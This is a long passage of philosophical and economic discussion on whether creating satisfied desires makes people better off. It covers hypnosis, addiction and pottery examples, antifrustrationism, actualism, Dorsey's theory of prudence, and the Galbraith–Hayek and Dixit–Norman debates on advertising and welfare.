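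The next argument concerns desires that go unsatisfied. Suppose an advertisement makes a child want a toy that her parents will never afford. The advertiser seems to have harmed her by giving her the desire. If a new frustrated desire makes a person worse off, it would be odd if a new satisfied one didn't benefit her.

Defenders of the reactive view can reply that people accept the same asymmetry elsewhere. Many believe that it is wrong to create a miserable person but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Fehige's antifrustrationism is similarly asymmetric, since it treats frustrated desires as bad and satisfied ones as no better than having no desire. The trouble is that Lena's friend would then have harmed her if she had come to want a kiln she could never afford, but the new desire would have added nothing if all went well. More generally, the desire created by introducing someone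 to a hobby could make that person worse off but never better off.

Dietz's remaining argument, about death, is the hardest for the reactive view to answer. Death is usually bad for people because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have brought. On the reactive view, it deprives them only of what would have satisfied the desires they already have. But a newborn has no desires about the distant future, and a carefree teenager or a heartbroken lover may have none either, yet each would lose a great deal by dying. A person at fifty mostly wants things she didn't want at fifteen, so the reactive view leaves out much of what she would have lost by dying young.

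The proactive view can explain this loss because a longer life contains more satisfied desires, but the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that Parfit rejects. He compares fifty superb years with an endless series of days that are barely worth living, each containing a few small pleasures. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, a long enough drab life is better than the fifty years.

Heathwood accepts this result and argues for it in steps. A life twice as long as the superb one, with each year 95% as good, seems better than the original. Doubling the length again, with another small drop in quality, seems better still. After ninety such steps, each year is only about a hundredth as good as a year of the first life, yet each step seemed like an improvement. Anyone who prefers the original fifty-year life must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements must end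 in a better life.

### Fitting the person to the world

The difference between beliefs and desires supports the reactive view. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. If a man believes that a vase is broken, finds it whole and smashes it, he has made his belief true in the wrong way. Dietz suggests that giving people desires for what they are going to get anyway may be a similar kind of cheating. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* notes that if a theory requires only a match between attitudes and the world, people can produce that match by changing either one.

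This describes what is wrong in Kate's case very well, since the tree was already red and the pill changed her desires to fit it. It has less force against the pottery class, because although Lena's friend gave her a desire, Lena then changed the world to fit it by making pots.

The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for someone must suit her. A defender of the proactive view may say that a new desire guarantees this, because the person gets something she cares about. Rosati answers that hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination could make a woman care about things that are alien to her. Such things would not suit her, even though "she has been made to fit them".

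Dietz takes Rosati's argument to favour the reactive view, because it ties a person's good to what she is already like. But that includes more than her desires. Lena may have had patience and good hands for years before she tried pottery, so it suited her before she wanted it. Rosati's argument can explain why the pottery class is better for Lena than hypnosis would be, but it doesn't show that new desires never bring a benefit. Rosati's examples also involve ways of changing people that many would object to whatever the result.

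Desire theories attract people because they seem to make well-being subjective, meaning that nothing is good for a person unless she cares about it. Another argument against the proactive view, from Dietz, is that it abandons this subjectivity. It treats satisfied desires as goods to collect, much as other theories treat knowledge or pleasure, and implies that Ruth should have more of them even if she has no wish to. A defender can correctly reply that Ruth still wants each thing at the time. But she never wanted to have more satisfied desires, and the proactive view counts having more as good for her anyway.

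Dietz adds that the reactive view fits David Hume's picture of reason as the slave of the passions. On this picture, people find themselves with certain basic desires, and reasoning can help satisfy those desires but cannot determine which ones they should have. But this is a claim about reasoning, and a person may have no reason to pursue something that would benefit her.

Heathwood uses that gap in a case that resembles Rawls's charge. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that bores you. You could never return home or see your family again. But a pill would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Your present life is good, with the usual disappointments, but the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have while living it.

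On the reactive view, you would be right to think the offer terrible, because it would sacrifice nearly everything you now care about. Heathwood says he wouldn't consider it either, but he believes the new life would be better for him. He denies that refusing is irrational, because he rejects the assumption that the only rational ultimate aim is to make one's own life go as well as possible. He leaves open what does make the refusal rational. Barry returned to the subject in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* (2008), where he also denies that people who value satisfied wants are irrational if they don't cultivate wants that are easy to satisfy.

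Heathwood's answer works for someone who is choosing for herself, but Rawls was criticising utilitarians, who hold that people should produce as much well-being as they can. If the new life is better, a utilitarian has a reason to slip the pill into somebody else's drink. A utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by saying that nobody can compare a person's welfare across such different sets of desires. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out that this would remove the reason to prevent such manipulation as well as the reason to carry it out.

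### Desires that are satisfied from the start

Hemmerich's problem for the proactive view concerns trivially satisfied desires, where what the person wants is already the case when she starts to want it. His main example is Gertrude, who on turning 80 forms a desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake, because she thinks a good life has to reach a certain length. The balance of her satisfied over frustrated desires goes up at once, and so does the proportion satisfied, unless it was already 100%. If she then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55, the balance rises each time. Hemmerich finds it absurd that this could make her better off.

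Gertrude's desire passes the usual tests for which desires count. It is about her own life as a whole, she can give a reason for it, and she would still have it if she learned all the facts. A theorist could exclude desires that are already satisfied when they arise, but then Dorothy's strong desire to live past 50 would count if she formed it a second before her fiftieth birthday and not if she formed it a second later.

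Excluding desires that are almost certain to be satisfied later would treat Dorothy's two desires alike, but it would also exclude too much. Eve wants to see her friend Florence, and they have arranged to meet for coffee. Florence is reliable, so Eve's desire is almost certain to be satisfied, and the theory would imply that seeing Florence does Eve no good.

Heathwood's distinction between attraction and mere behavioural desire handles some of these cases. In his example, Lois overhears museum visitors talking about dinosaurs and forms the desire not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other, but she knows a dinosaur will never eat her and feels nothing about it, so on his theory the new desire does not benefit her.

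Gertrude's case is harder to dismiss, because she might really be attracted to the idea of a long life. Hemmerich stipulates that she is neither glad nor grateful to have had one. Heathwood could question whether that is possible, since he holds that anyone who is attracted to something and believes she has it thereby takes pleasure in it. If Gertrude is pleased, it is no longer absurd to say that she is better off.

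This reply works only when people know that their desires are satisfied. Hemmerich also mentions the desire to be liked by one's friends. Suppose a man's friends like him, but he has never thought about whether they do. He then begins to want them to like him, without knowing that they already do. All he has gained is something to worry about, but a theory that counts satisfied desires even when people don't know they are satisfied implies that his life has improved.

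Some desire theorists accept odd results of this kind. They say that counting blades of grass may be good for a strange man whose passion it is. Hemmerich replies that trivially satisfied desires make this response much harder to accept, because they concern everybody. Without being given anything, a person who cares nothing for arithmetic could then become better off by starting to want 396 + 575 to equal 971, and better off still by wanting other sums to come out as they do.

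## Theories on which creating a satisfied desire adds nothing

According to Barry's slogan, satisfying desires is good, but creating satisfied desires is neutral. This gives the answer many people want about the addictive drug, Kate's red tree and Gertrude's new wish to live past 70. Turning the slogan into a theory of well-being is much harder, because a created desire soon becomes one of the desires a person already has, and satisfying it then seems good for her.

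Dietz uses this difficulty to set two tests. A hypnotist makes a woman, Joan, want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she now wants the book, so owning it will benefit her. She has a self-interested reason to buy it, and her friends have a reason to buy it for her. Dietz calls this principle Post-Acquisition Benefit.

His other principle, Bystander Benefit, concerns a bystander who acts before the hypnosis. He can't prevent it, but he knows it is coming, so he orders the book for Joan to have by the time she wants it. Dietz finds it hard to deny that the bystander benefits her too. The bystander can't affect whether she will want the book, and it shouldn't matter that he has to act before she wants it.

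There are three outcomes to compare. Joan may never want the book, she may want it and have it, or she may want it and lack it. The two tests imply that

wanting it and having it > wanting it and lacking it.

Anyone who thinks that the hypnotist does Joan no favour, even if he also supplies the book, will add that

never wanting it ≥ wanting it and having it.

Never wanting the book is therefore better for her than wanting it and lacking it. So if each outcome has one fixed score, a theory that passes both tests and implies that the hypnosis doesn't benefit her must also imply that a new frustrated desire is a harm. Philosophers who dislike the implications of this view have instead let the score vary with what actually happens, the time, or who is judging.

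### Antifrustrationism

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, accepts fixed scores. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. Only frustrated preferences affect how good a life is, and they make it worse. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes. Peter Singer, whom Dietz quotes, suggested picturing this as a moral ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it "merely cancels out the debit".

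Joan starts at 0. The hypnosis takes her to −1, and the book brings her back to 0. Buying the book benefits her once she wants it, and so does ordering it in advance, because that prevents a debit that would otherwise appear. But a hypnotist who creates the desire and then supplies the book leaves her no better off overall, as does a salesman who talks a customer into wanting something and then sells it to her.

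The theory also gives the verdict Parfit wanted on the drug. Before her injection, Ruth had eight satisfied desires and two frustrated ones, all equally strong. The addiction frustrated her wish to be free of it.

| Life | Satisfied minus frustrated | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the injection | 8 − 2 = 6 | −2 |
| Ruth after a year on the drug | 372 − 3 = 369 | −3 |
| Ruth with all ten desires satisfied | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 |
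| Ruth never born | 0 | 0 |
| A life with a million satisfied desires and one frustrated | 999,999 | −1 |

The 365 satisfied cravings no longer outweigh anything, so the drug makes Ruth slightly worse off. But the last three rows show a problem with this view. A life with no desires scores 0, and adding satisfied desires doesn't change that, so a person who gets everything she ever wants also scores 0. Someone who never exists has no frustrated desires and scores 0 too. A single frustrated desire therefore makes a life worse than never existing, however many satisfied desires the life contains.

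The theory has equally bleak implications for people already alive. Hemmerich's Anna, whose depression has left her with no desire except to lie in bed, scores 0, the highest possible score. Death is bad for Ruth only if it frustrates desires she has, and it spares her any frustrations that more years would bring. If we add up frustration across people, a world with one person who has fifty frustrated desires and no satisfied ones is better than a world with a hundred people who each have a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated one.

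Fehige accepts that his view is pessimistic. Dietz names David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, as another philosopher who accepts pessimism, but he expects most people to hesitate to do so. He also points out that the reasons for liking the reactive view had nothing to do with pessimism. Someone can object to hypnosis because it makes a person's desires alien to her, and still think that a life full of satisfied desires is well worth having.

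Dietz also argues that antifrustrationism misses the point of the reactive view, which was to make a person's good depend on what she cares about. Antifrustrationism treats frustrated desires as evils to avoid, whether or not the person minds having them, much as a negative version of hedonism treats pain as bad and denies that pleasure is good. A pill that removed Ruth's two frustrated desires would raise her score by 2, and she would be better off even if she wanted to keep them, unless that wish was at least as strong as the two together. So under antifrustrationism, people can't gain by adding desires, but they can still gain by getting rid of desires that are hard to satisfy.

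### Why a satisfied desire might count for nothing

A defence of antifrustrationism has to explain why full satisfaction should be the zero point. In *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, St. Jules (2019) adapts Fehige's argument about rational choice. Suppose that Joan wants the book and could have had it at no cost, but chose an outcome in which she lacks it. Her choice was irrational, given what she wants. If she doesn't want the book, no choice of hers can be irrational for failing to satisfy a desire for it. So, other things being equal, it is always rational to choose an outcome in which she never wants the book, but not one in which she wants it and could have had it but doesn't.

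This argument works best when all three outcomes are available. Suppose that every copy of the book has been destroyed, so that Joan can only want it in vain or not want it. Under St. Jules's own rules, the desire by itself doesn't show either choice to be irrational in this comparison. To conclude that she is better off not wanting the book, he has to carry over the ranking from the case in which she could have had it, which assumes that adding or removing a third option never changes how two others compare. He openly relies on that assumption in a related argument about suffering, and many people would grant it, but the harm of frustration doesn't follow from the point about rationality alone.

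A commenter on his post objected that the reasoning could be reversed. A joyful mind has an interest in existing, just as a suffering mind has an interest in not existing. If we can ignore the joyful mind's interest when nobody is there to have it, we can ignore the suffering mind's interest too, and then it would be no better for the suffering mind not to exist. The commenter thought the asymmetry came entirely from "setting the zero point at the maximally fulfilled interest".

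St. Jules replied with a comparison to promises, which he takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. You have no reason to make a promise just because you could keep it, but you do have a reason not to make one you would break. He thinks interests work the same way. In his example from marketing, being able to make someone want a product and then buy it is no reason to do so.

Promises show that such an asymmetry is coherent, but they are less help in deciding whether desires have it. A person who wants nothing seems to be missing a great deal, while a person who has made no promises isn't missing anything for that reason alone. St. Jules accepts the larger consequences of his position, including that the happiness of future people is no reason to prevent human extinction. If someone finds this harder to believe than the claim that a pottery class is beneficial, they can reasonably take it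 as evidence against comparing desires to promises.

Antifrustrationism also needs frustration to be bad in itself, and a desire theorist could doubt that. A man may want it to snow on his birthday and not mind at all when it stays dry. Perhaps getting what they are averse to is bad for people, while going without something they want is only the absence of a good. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, considers what the corresponding bad is if desire satisfaction is good. If it is getting what one is averse to, an antifrustrationist could count that as the bad instead of frustration, but Joan would then be no worse off for wanting a book she lacks unless lacking it bothered her.

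The dispute has a long literature, much of it in population ethics, where the question is whether to create people. *Antifrustrationism*, a page of research questions from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with future suffering, lists eight critiques and calls those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting.

### Counting only actual desires

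Barry wrote that it was good to satisfy "the wants that I actually have". Taken literally, this suggests a theory called actualism. Actualists judge how well off Joan would have been if things had gone differently by how far that would have satisfied the desires she actually has. They ignore desires she would have had but doesn't have.

If nobody hypnotises Joan, actualists can say that she has missed nothing, because hypnotising her and giving her the book would not have satisfied any of her actual desires. If somebody does hypnotise her, she actually wants the book, so it benefits her. The theory therefore passes both of Dietz's tests.

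The theory can even imply that the hypnosis itself didn't make her better off. Suppose the hypnotist would have bought her the book anyway. Without the hypnosis, she would have owned a book she didn't want. But actualists judge that outcome by the desire she has now, so they count the book as equally good for her with or without the hypnosis.

Dietz finds this implausible, since an unwanted book would have done her no good. He cites a more extreme case from the philosopher Eden Lin. If actualism is true, a person could have been well off in a life that frustrated every desire she would have had in it, as long as that life satisfied the desires she actually has.

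Dietz adds that the hypnotist can foresee that Joan will receive a benefit if he creates the desire and supplies the book, and that she won't if he leaves her alone. A salesman is in an even better position, because he would never have given the product away. Without his pitch and sale, the customer would have gone home with nothing. Judged by the desire she now has, that would have been worse for her, so actualism implies that she is better off for having met him.

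### Counting only present desires

Other theorists exclude future desires. On the view Heathwood calls Life Preferentism, one life is better for a person than another if she now prefers it, or would prefer it if she knew enough. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered a view of this kind, on which a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do.

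Before the hypnosis, Joan has no desire for the book, so the hypnotist cannot benefit her by making her want it and then giving it to her. Once she wants it, giving it to her does benefit her. This fits the slogan well and passes the test about desires a person already has.

A theory that counts only present desires fails the test about the bystander. When he orders the book, Joan doesn't want it yet, so the theory implies that he is doing nothing for her, even though he knows she will want it by the time it arrives. The theory has the same problem with ordinary prudence. A young man who doesn't care about his old age will want money when he is seventy, and it seems good for him to save some now. But the theory implies that saving is good for him only if he already cares about his old age.

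Dietz mentions two other problems. The theory has trouble accounting for self-sacrifice. If a mother most prefers a life in which she gives up her career to nurse her son, the theory implies that this life is best for her and that she hasn't sacrificed anything. The theory also implies that the truth about what would make a person's whole life go better can change from one day to the next. It is false on Monday that owning *The Song of Roland* would make Joan's life go better, but true on Tuesday, even though the facts about what happens in her life are the same on both days.

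### Counting only desires that an ideal self would endorse

Many desire theorists count only desires that a person would want herself to have if she were well informed and thought carefully. Dietz argues that whether this rule excludes implanted desires depends on whose careful thought we consult.

If we consult Joan as she is before the hypnosis, she probably won't endorse wanting the book, because she has no interest in it and wanting it wouldn't help her get anything else. This result comes from asking her early, which brings back the problems about saving and about the bystander. Her being informed has little to do with it. If we also consult her future self, she will have the desire by then, and she may still want the book after learning everything about the poem. In that case the desire counts and the hypnosis benefits her.

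Idealising works better for desires that rest on mistakes. It would exclude Joan's desire if the hypnotist had made her think the book was worth a fortune. She might also disown the desire on learning where it came from, but she would then be objecting to the hypnosis, and idealising would still count any new desire whose history she didn't mind.

### Judging from the position of whoever creates the desire

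Dietz constructs another theory, the choice-relative view, which he thinks a defender of the reactive view needs if she accepts both tests and rejects antifrustrationism. The hypnotist is deciding whether Joan's new desire will exist and so should ignore it, but the bystander should count it. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits someone, from the position of a particular judge at a particular time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that judge does at that time.

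Joan then has no single level of well-being. Here is how the hypnosis and the book look from each position, assuming the hypnotist will go ahead.

| Who is judging, and when | Does creating the satisfied desire benefit Joan? | Does giving her the book benefit her? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypnotist, as he decides | No | No |
| The bystander, before the hypnosis | Yes | Yes |
| The hypnotist, after the hypnosis | Yes | Yes |
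| Joan, before a hypnosis that she can't prevent | Yes | Yes |

The theory gives the answers that the tests require about the book, but its answers about creating the desire are mostly the ones it was supposed to avoid. On this theory, a bystander watching the hypnotist can correctly judge that he is doing Joan a favour. The hypnotist can't make that judgement when he acts, but he can the next day.

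The biggest problem for this theory is how Joan herself should judge the hypnosis. Because she has no control over it, the theory implies that she should count it as good for her before it happens, while the hypnotist should not. Dietz calls this difference a strange kind of paternalism, and it is a poor result for a view that people adopted partly to respect Joan's autonomy.

Judgements about well-being would also vary a great deal in daily life, because people have more influence over the desires of their families than over those of strangers, and that influence changes over time. A man's neighbour could correctly judge that he is doing well while his wife correctly judges that he is doing badly.

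The rule also leaves open how to treat frustrated desires. Dietz's wording restricts only the benefits of satisfaction. If the rule restricted the harms of frustration in the same way, a hypnotist who made Joan crave a book that no longer exists would do her no harm from his own position. If it restricted only the benefits, he could harm her by creating desires but never help her that way.

### Dorsey's rule about reasons

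The philosopher Dale Dorsey places a restriction on people's reasons for action rather than on well-being. In 2019 he proposed that a person has a prudential reason, meaning a reason to look after her own interests, to do something only if it would promote what she desires independently of doing it. He developed the idea in his 2021 book *A Theory of Prudence*.

Dorsey distinguishes the things that are good for a person from her welfare score, which measures how well off she is overall. If she desires apples more than oranges, both are good for her, and apples rank higher on her list of goods. Like defenders of the object view, he takes the good to be the apple itself. She has prudential reason to pursue the things on her list, but the fact that an action would add its own result to the list doesn't give her a reason to do it.

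This handles the hypnosis case well if we extend it to reasons for helping other people. The hypnotist has no reason of this kind to make Joan want the book. If he makes her want it anyway, he then has a reason to give it to her. The bystander has a reason to order the book all along, because Joan will want it whatever the bystander does. These differences are not odd either, since everybody accepts that different people have reasons to do different things at different times.

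Dorsey tests the rule on a case he adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. An athlete dreams of Olympic-quality achievements. If he pursues them, he will have mixed success. He could instead take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey thinks it would be "a terrible tragedy" for him to be content with shuffleboard. The rule explains why he has no reason to take the pill, since his desire to be competent at shuffleboard would depend on taking it.

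Suppose the athlete has ten equally strong sporting ambitions and will achieve six of them. The pill would replace them all with one desire for shuffleboard, as strong as the ten together. If each desire counts only while he has it, he scores 6 − 4 = 2 for sport and 10 for shuffleboard on the summative theory. On antifrustrationism he scores −4 for sport and 0 for shuffleboard, so he is better off with the pill on that theory too. This is a serious weakness in antifrustrationism, because the case closely resembles the one Rawls complained about, in which a person gives up a difficult ambition for an easier one.

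Dorsey agrees that the pill would give the athlete a higher welfare score, so he has to say that the athlete has prudential reason to refuse something that would make him better off. Dietz objects that the case supports refusing the pill but not the claim that the athlete would be better off taking it, since people who call the result a tragedy surely think the pill would make him worse off. To show that prudence and well-being can conflict, Dorsey would need a case in which it seems both that the athlete should refuse for his own sake and that he would be better off accepting.

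Dorsey could stop talking about welfare scores altogether. Dietz replies that Dorsey explains prudential reasons as reasons concerning a person's well-being, and it is hard to say what well-being is if nobody is ever well or badly off. Dietz also thinks the proposal departs too far from common sense, since people constantly judge how well somebody's life is going.

This objection seems right about the athlete, but it doesn't show that Dorsey's rule gives the wrong advice. Other critics have tried to show that.

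### Reasons to change what one wants

Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, describes a man who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent. If he tries, he will be poor and think badly of himself. He has a gift for engineering and would do well at it. Yu thinks the man has some reason to replace his ambition to be a violinist with an ambition to be an engineer. Rawls used nearly the same example to show what was wrong with people who would make such a change. Yu also describes a man who strongly wants to be taller. Nothing can change his height, so he has a reason to try to want the height he has.

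Dorsey has a partial answer. The violinist presumably already wants money and self-respect, so changing careers would promote things he desires independently of the change. The short man probably wants to stop feeling bad about his height. If he doesn't feel bad and simply has a frustrated wish, it is less clear that he has any reason to get rid of the wish.

Yu's solution keeps the ordinary desire theory and looks for desires that the examples leave out. He discusses another of Dorsey's characters, Faith, a pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. The desire theory seems to imply that she should be indifferent between the two. But Yu thinks a real person in her position would also want to keep the desires that are central to who she is, and would not want anyone to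 alter her mind artificially. The pill would frustrate those desires, so the theory can explain why she should refuse it.

This is plausible, and it would explain why many people recoil from hypnosis. But it depends on how strong the hidden desires are. Ruth's wish to be free of addiction is such a desire, and on the summative theory her cravings outweighed it. Faith would also have to take the pill if it gave her a strong enough love of being a pilot.

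Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, argues that Faith has no more reason to become an astronaut than to take the pill. He suspects that people are misled because they dislike mind-altering pills, may give weight to her long history of wanting to be an astronaut, and think of being an astronaut as the greater achievement. He first replaces the pill with further thought. Faith already has all the relevant information, but if she thinks a bit longer, being a pilot will start to appeal to her more. Dorsey's rule seems to imply that she should stop thinking and sign up for the tests.

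Heathwood then gives a case without the other two features. Riesen must paint his new house white or grey. The colours cost the same, and he had no earlier view about them. He now prefers white, but if he kept thinking he would come to prefer grey, and he will be happy for ever with whichever he picks. According to Dorsey's rule, Riesen ought to choose white at once, because he already wants it, whereas he would want grey only if he kept thinking. Heathwood says it doesn't matter whether he chooses white now or keeps thinking and chooses grey.

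That seems correct about Riesen, and it counts against any rule that ignores a desire merely because a choice would create it. But it is less relevant to the athlete, who has organised his life around sport, whereas Riesen's taste in paint is a passing preference. Someone could agree that Riesen may change his mind freely and still think that the athlete would lose something important. She would then have to explain the loss by the place sport has in his life, as Yu tries to do, and not by the fact that the pill creates a new desire.

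In Heathwood's last case, Steven has severe depression and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather or about whether he will like it later. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold. But he will like the cold only if he takes that drug, so Dorsey's rule gives him no reason to choose it.

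An antifrustrationist can explain Steven's choice, because one drug creates a satisfied desire, which counts for nothing, and the other creates a frustrated desire, which counts against taking that drug. Dorsey might therefore amend his rule so that people have reasons to avoid creating frustrated desires but no reasons to create satisfied ones. The amended rule would imply the right choice for Steven, but it would still imply that Riesen should choose white without delay.

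Dietz's argument seems to have drawn few direct replies. Heathwood's article appeared a year later and covers some of the same ground without citing it. If Heathwood is right that changing one's desires to fit the world is as good for a person as changing the world to fit them, the theories that Dietz criticises are unnecessary. Dietz suggests that defenders of these theories look for a better model in recent work in population ethics, including Frick's. Frick's comparison with promises, taken as a claim about reasons, would easily pass Dietz's tests, because a person who has made a promise has a reason to keep it however she came to make it. But anyone who used the comparison would, like Dorsey, still have to say whether Joan is better off after the hypnotist has given her both the desire and the book.

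Dietz offers some consolation to people who accept the proactive view. The athlete may have a reason to be true to himself, and other people may have a reason to respect his autonomy, even if the pill would make him better off. Those reasons can outweigh a gain in well-being. But where a new desire doesn't conflict with satisfying any existing one, or where the gain is large enough, Dietz thinks the proactive view implies that people ought to create satisfied desires.

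## Whether it matters how a desire was produced

The hypnotist who made Joan want *The Song of Roland* and the friend who took Lena to a pottery class both gave somebody a new desire. Most people think better of the friend, and an obvious explanation is that the two produced the desires in different ways. Anyone who accepts this explanation can reject premise 3 of the objection, which treats a desire that somebody produced like any other. They can say instead that a desire counts towards a person's good only if it arose in a suitable way. It is hard to say which ways are suitable without ruling out most of what people want.

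### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that production creates

Economists have often argued that production matters however rich a society becomes, because people always want more. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) replied that this argument fails if production creates the wants as well as the goods. The dependence effect is his name for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. It can be passive, as when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, or active, through advertising and salesmanship.

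Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or chamber pots. We would have every reason to applaud an effort to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith concludes that welfare may be no higher at a high level of production than at a lower one. An antifrustrationist would say much the same, since on that view creating a want and then satisfying it adds no value.

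Galbraith also makes a stronger claim, that wants cannot be urgent if somebody has to contrive them. He points out that nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food, and that advertisers succeed only with people too comfortable to know what they want. But one of his own examples counts against this claim. A humanitarian begs passers-by for money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need beds as urgently as anyone, even though the doctor produced the need. The example shows that the town should stop the doctor and give him no credit for treating his victims, but not that their need is unimportant.

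The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the stronger claim. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thought innate wants were probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted literature, for example, before somebody had written some. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope came from outside him, and schools try to instil such tastes in the young. He argued that if wants were unimportant whenever production created them, all the arts would have little value.

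This is a good answer to the claim that contrived wants can't be urgent, but it doesn't answer Galbraith's other claim. Hayek's wish for another Trollope novel may matter a great deal now, but that doesn't settle whether he is better off than if he had never acquired the wish. Most people would say that he is, but, as with Lena's pottery class, his enjoyment could explain why.

Hayek also concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He denies that any producer can, because each firm's efforts compete with those of other firms and with the example of friends and neighbours. This reply depends on sellers having limited power, so it gives no reassurance about anyone who has much more power over a particular person's wants than an advertiser had in 1961.

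### What an advertisement is worth when it changes tastes

Economists usually measure a buyer's gain as the most she would pay for something minus what she pays. Suppose an advertisement raises the most a woman would pay for a hat from $2 to $10, and she buys it for $6. She has lost $4 by her old taste and gained $4 by her new one. If the seller spent $3 making the hat and $1 on the advertisement, he has earned $2. The buyer and seller together are $2 worse off by her old taste and $6 better off by her new one.

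Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, measure welfare by the old tastes if the advertisement merely persuaded people and by the new ones if it informed them. For example, someone who learns from an advertisement that broccoli is healthy was already getting the health benefit when she ate it, so her new taste is the better guide to what broccoli does for her. This rule makes welfare depend on where a taste came from, and it handles schooling badly. A pupil who has come to love Trollope has learned some facts about the novels, but that isn't the main change. If we therefore go by his old taste, every Trollope novel he buys counts as a loss to him.

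In *Advertising and Welfare*, a 1976 working paper published as a journal article in 1978, the economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman allow us to use consumers' tastes from either before or after the advertising, so long as we judge both situations by the same tastes. They find that a monopolist whose advertising raises prices does too much of it by either standard.

For example, a company might be the only maker of a toy that costs nothing to produce. At a price of p dollars it can sell 10 − p toys, so it earns the most by selling 5 at $5 each. If an $8 campaign then lets it sell 12 − p toys, it earns the most by selling 6 at $6 each. Its revenue rises from $25 to $36, so it gains $3 after paying for the campaign.

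| | By the old tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers of 5 toys | $37.50 | $47.50 |
| Value to buyers of 6 toys | $42.00 | $54.00 |
| Gain from the sixth toy | $4.50 | $6.50 |
| Cost of the campaign | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Overall change | −$3.50 | −$1.50 |

The campaign is profitable for the company but wasteful for everyone taken together, whether we judge it by people's tastes before or after the advertising. The company gains an extra dollar on each of the five toys it was already selling, but its customers pay that dollar. Dixit and Norman's general argument concerns small increases in advertising, for which the two standards give almost the same answer.

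The first five toys are worth $10 more to buyers under their new tastes than under their old ones, and Dixit and Norman's method leaves out this possible benefit. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) surveys the dispute and sets out an alternative that counts the increase, by judging the earlier situation by the earlier tastes and the later situation by the later ones. On this alternative, the toy campaign produces a gain of $8.50. Economists can't tell from these calculations whether strengthening a desire that will be satisfied makes a person better off, which is also the question about the boy who watched trailers until he was desperate to see a film he would have seen anyway. If it does, the $10 should be counted, and if it doesn't, Dixit and Norman are right to leave it out.

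Other objections concern the argument's assumptions. Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, says the argument fails when there is more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who got the goods before the advertising are the ones who would value them most after it. Suppose there is one concert ticket, for which Ann would pay $7 and Bob $2. An advertisement raises what Bob would pay to $10, so he buys the ticket instead of Ann. Judged by tastes after the advertisement, the ticket has gone to someone who values it $3 more than Ann does, a gain that does not appear in an analysis with a single consumer.

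It does not always matter whether we judge an outcome by a person's old tastes or her new ones. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), describes two traders with a fixed stock of two goods between them. One spends part of his stock on persuading the other to want what he sells, and gets such a good price that he ends up with more of both goods. The other trader must then have less of both, so she is worse off by any ordinary tastes, old or new. Steedman points out that old and new tastes can also disagree, as they do over the hat.

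Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy deny that there are two sets of tastes to choose between. Their paper *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) treats an advertisement as another thing people consume, one that makes the advertised product worth more to them. In *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article about their work, Murphy compares advertisements to films. Going to a film makes people want popcorn, but nobody concludes that the film has changed their tastes. On this account, the woman's preferences never changed. She always valued an advertised hat at $10 and an unadvertised one at $2, so she gains $4 by buying the advertised hat for $6.

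Under this theory, advertising can still make people worse off. Becker and Murphy think many television advertisements make viewers anxious, envious or guilty, and that broadcasters supply enjoyable programmes to compensate them. Suppose the hat advertisement made the woman feel so shabby that she would have paid $5 to avoid it. Having seen it, she is right to buy the hat, but she ends up $1 worse off than if she had never seen it. Much of the benefit she gets from the hat only makes up for harm the advertisement did, which was Galbraith's complaint. Bagwell adds that some people get no compensation, such as those who see an advertisement on a passing bus.

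But Becker and Murphy's approach assumes an answer to the question that Galbraith and Hayek left open. We could equally say that Joan's preferences never changed, and that she has always valued *The Song of Roland* more highly when it is combined with hypnosis. Once she is hypnotised, her willingness to buy the book shows that she prefers it to the money, but not that being hypnotised and owning the book is better for her than neither. We could ask what she would have paid beforehand to undergo or avoid the hypnosis, but then we would be judging by her old tastes after all.

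### Preferences that adapt to limited options

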